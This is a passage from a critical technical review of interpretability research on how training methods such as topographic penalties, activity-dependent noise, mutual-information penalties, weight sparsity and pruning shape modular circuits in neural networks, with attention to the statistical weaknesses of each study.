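Kerce describes these effects as 5 to 23 times larger than the control's. The 23 is the ratio of two averages, 1.15 and 0.05, neither of which differs reliably from zero. The 95% interval for the 1.15 runs from −0.38 to 3.12. Its positive sign means that the model did slightly better without the heads, so if the effect is real, the heads were interfering with the task.

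The spread of the Winograd effects is more informative. Their standard deviation was 6.32 points with per-layer losses and 0.63 in the control, so removing the heads changed individual answers much more with per-layer losses. This is evidence of sensitivity, which a fragile network would also show. The difference in spread may also partly reflect the models' confidence, because a small change in a token's score changes its probability $p$ in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is about eleven times larger at 30% than at 2%.

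The capitalisation result rests on eight cases, and its size is uncertain. A heat map in the same paper gives −2.7 and −0.7 for this ablation instead of −11.4 and −2.1. According to the heat map, removing the capitalisation heads from the control also lowered its accuracy on gender by 3.3 points, a larger effect on gender than any ablation had in the other model. The control may therefore depend on particular heads as much as the other model does, but on different heads. Kerce removed heads with the same numbers from both models, but heads with the same number may do different things in separately trained models.

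The experiment is also a poor test of backup computation because all the removed heads are in the last layer, so only that layer's MLP and the final normalisation can respond to their removal. It gives better evidence of specialisation. With per-layer losses, removing the capitalisation heads hardly affected gender, and vice versa, which is a small double dissociation. Per-layer training may have created this division or only exposed it. Removing larger groups of heads from the control would show whether it has the same modules, hidden by redundancy.

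### Similar weights for neighbouring neurons

Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, arranged a vision transformer's units on a grid and penalised neighbours for having different weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{adjacent}} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2 .$$

The penalty was applied to the matrix that combines the attention heads' outputs in each of 12 blocks. The model was trained on 100 ImageNet classes, three times for each value of $\alpha$.

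For each of 20 classes, they found the 16 units most active on that class. They copied these units' values from an image of the class into the network as it processed an image of another class, and measured how much the output score changed. They then divided this change by the change from copying 16 random units. They also measured each unit's class selectivity on a scale from 0 to 1.

| $\alpha$ | Effect relative to random units | Mean distance between the 16 units | Mean selectivity | Accuracy |
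|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 10.60 | 0.234 | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 10.53 | 0.235 | 61.4% |
| 1 | 2.79 | 9.95 | 0.236 | 59.6% |

The group's influence rose by two thirds while single units became no more selective. These two properties can change independently, although people often assume that a network with clean modules must have clean neurons. Suppose copying any one of the 16 units moves the class score by 1, up or down. If the directions are random, the total effect is typically about $\sqrt{16} = 4$, but if they all agree it is 16, so the group can become four times as influential without any unit responding differently to the classes.

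It is less clear that the influence became concentrated in local clusters on the grid. Random units are 10.62 apart on average, so even the strongest penalty brought the 16 units only about 6% closer together. At $\alpha = 0.1$, their distance did not change significantly, but about half of the total gain in influence had already occurred. The experiment also did not measure damage to other classes, so a more influential group is not necessarily more specific.

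Ranka and colleagues used only one dataset, and they calculated their small p-values as if 60 combinations of class and training run were independent. Comparing the averages of the three runs gives p = 0.08. In a four-layer model the ratio never exceeded 1.42, though that model also differed in width and training. At the strongest penalty, SAEs needed 11% fewer active features, but differences in accuracy could explain much of that drop. The SAEs still used more than 1,100 features per token, too many to be called sparse.

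The penalty may add redundancy, because neighbouring units with similar weights can compensate for each other. This would make edits to whole groups more effective but weaken edits to single units. The method is therefore unlikely to work by removing redundancy.

### Noise that grows with activity

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* trained networks to compute four independent functions, each of a different input. With ordinary training, the networks mixed the inputs in the hidden layers and separated them again at the output. Adding noise to the hidden neurons prevented the mixing, but only if the noise grew with the neurons' activity.

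If neuron $j$ has activity $h_j$ and its noise has variance $\sigma^2 |h_j|^p$, the noise passes through the outgoing weights $W_{ij}$ and adds an expected squared error of

$$\sigma^2 \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\, |h_j|^p$$

to the next layer's input. With $p = 0$ this is ordinary weight decay, which stays the same if one rotates the hidden layer and so does not favour giving each function its own neurons. With $p = 1$ or $p = 2$, the penalty depends on which neurons are active. The networks then developed four groups, visible as four eigenvalues near zero followed by a large gap. Adding the penalty directly to the loss worked as well, without any noise.

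Dropout is noise of this kind because switching off a neuron causes an error proportional to its activity. It produced modular wiring here too, which may help explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' pruned VGG more clusterable. Tanh and sigmoid networks became less modular than ReLU networks under the same penalty.

The training created wiring that matched the task. When the task required mixing two inputs before applying the functions, the first layer had three groups and the later layers had four. When the mixing had to come last, only the final layer did the mixing. The study did not check whether a rotation would already separate the four functions in an ordinary network. If it would, the penalty partly exposed existing modules.

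The method needs a lot of data. The number of training examples needed for modules to appear grows roughly as $D\,m^D$, where $D$ is the number of inputs and $m$ depends on how finely the examples must cover each input's range. If $m = 5$, going from four inputs to eight requires 1,250 times as many examples. Strong noise also makes the network less accurate.

With enough data, the regularised networks withstood noise better than networks with weight decay. The study's evidence for better generalisation comes from a different experiment, in which the researchers built the modules into the wiring and used only weight decay. They trained these networks on pairs of inputs with the same sign and tested them on pairs with opposite signs. Most did as well on the new pairs as on the training pairs, while fully connected networks did much worse. This gain comes from the architecture, so it is not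 evidence that the regulariser improves generalisation.

### Penalising shared information in recurrent networks

Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, divided a recurrent network's neurons into two equal groups before training. They then penalised the mutual information between the groups, which is zero if one group's activity reveals nothing about the other's:

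$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{weights}} + \lambda_I\, \hat{I}(h^{(1)}; h^{(2)}) .$$

A second network, trained in alternation with the first, supplied the estimate $\hat{I}$. The middle term is ordinary weight decay.

One task was to remember two independent bits. Tomoda and colleagues computed Newman's $Q$ for the two groups, once from the correlations between neurons and once from the weights. The correlation score averaged 0.30 with the penalty and −0.02 without it. The weight score was only 0.11. If the groups have equal total weight, about 39% of that weight still crossed between them, compared with 50% if there were no division. In a second task, separating two mixed chaotic signals, the scores were 0.38 for correlations and 0.09 for weights.

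Activity can look well separated while the wiring is still largely mixed, and low mutual information doesn't guarantee two working modules. In 10 of the 20 memory networks, the weight score stayed below 0.1. In one of these, one group stored both bits while the other mostly produced noise, which satisfied the penalty because noise carries no information about the bits.

Tomoda and colleagues call the correlation score functional modularity, but they did not lesion either group, so it is unclear how removing either one would affect the network. They also did not test generalisation. All 20 networks trained with the penalty solved the memory task, as did all 20 trained without it.

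The penalty may only have moved existing modules onto the chosen neurons. Like the tanh networks that Saha and colleagues studied, the networks trained without the penalty may already have stored the two bits along separable directions that mix many neurons. Searching them for such directions would test this.

### Transformers with very few weights

The most thorough attempt to train a modular language model restricts its connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Unlike expert routing, which limits the weights each token uses, this method removes most connections for every token.

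They then studied 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quote to close a string. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few nodes as possible and fixed all the others at their average activation. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a component reads or writes one residual coordinate. Training continued until the circuit reached a loss of 0.15, which means a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

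The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, and another distinguishes single from double quotes. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely impaired performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

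These ablations measured only the damage to the task itself, so their effect on other tasks is unknown. The main components of the quote circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The other 32 may serve different tasks.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser shrank the circuits but worsened the model's predictions. Widening the models improved both circuit size and predictions, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

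### Are the small circuits real?

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. Measured by number of nodes, sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks and a smaller advantage on the third. But the search could also find circuits for behaviour that the model did not have. One test used a nonsense task in which the "right" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. A circuit of about 30 nodes performed this task with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she".

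Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. Many circuits did this and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model preferred the right pronoun 81% of the time.

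Part of the problem is that normalisation scales up the remaining nodes, as it does after other ablations, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. Keeping the original scale made the circuits much larger. Drori mostly set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, and using averages may give more faithful circuits. The results cast doubt on the search method more than on sparse training.

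One can also test sparse training without searching for circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single MLP weights and had a language model write a rule for when each one matters, such as "after a speech verb". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{rule}} - \text{CE}_{\text{intact}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{removed}} - \text{CE}_{\text{intact}}} .$$

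If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.004, and restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 0.75. A rule passed if restoring the weight where the rule applied gave a recovery of at least 0.75, restoring it everywhere else gave at most 0.25, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

On new text, 9.6% of the nonzero weights in one of Drori's sparse models passed reliably, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture. Gao and colleagues' model reached 15%. The dense model has about 50 times as many nonzero weights, so it contains more weights that pass. But few of its weights have a large effect on their own, while in the sparse models about a quarter of the high-impact weights passed. Sparse training seems to concentrate specific functions in fewer, more influential weights, making them better targets for an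 edit.

### Pruning a model after training

Removing weights from a trained model takes much less compute, but it does not seem to have the same effect. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned a vision transformer and measured how much more cleanly its weight graph divided into groups than shuffled copies did. This gap rose from 0.27 to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and to 1.03 with 90% removed.

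Zhang then looked for the smallest set of nodes that reproduced the model's decisions about each of 100 classes, while limiting the rescaling that Drori had identified. These circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes on average in the original model. They were 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points larger in the pruned models and overlapped at least as much. Retraining without pruning, as a control, enlarged the circuits slightly, and pruning enlarged them further.

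Pruning made the network's connections more modular but did not make its decisions more separate. Each class's circuit still contained what that class depended on. After pruning without retraining, restoring the removed weights in a class's own circuit undid most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere.

Zhang's pruned circuits contained three to nine times fewer weights, but only because the whole model had fewer. This effect probably also explains some of Gao and colleagues' 16-fold difference, since they counted connections, but it cannot explain Drori's smaller circuits, which are counted in nodes. Training under the constraint may reorganise the computation in a way that later pruning does not, although the two kinds of study also differ in task and in how many weights they removed.

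### Do dense models have the same modules?

If sparse training only reveals modules that dense models already have, an edit found in a sparse model should also work in a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with learned maps between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's channel for quote type from "double" to "single", used a map to translate the change, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit for choosing between a colon and a new line had a weaker effect.

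These edits show that the dense model has directions that control the same choices, but not that it normally uses them. A mistake shared by both kinds of model is better evidence of how dense models normally work. One sparse circuit measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability that had never been trained to match it.
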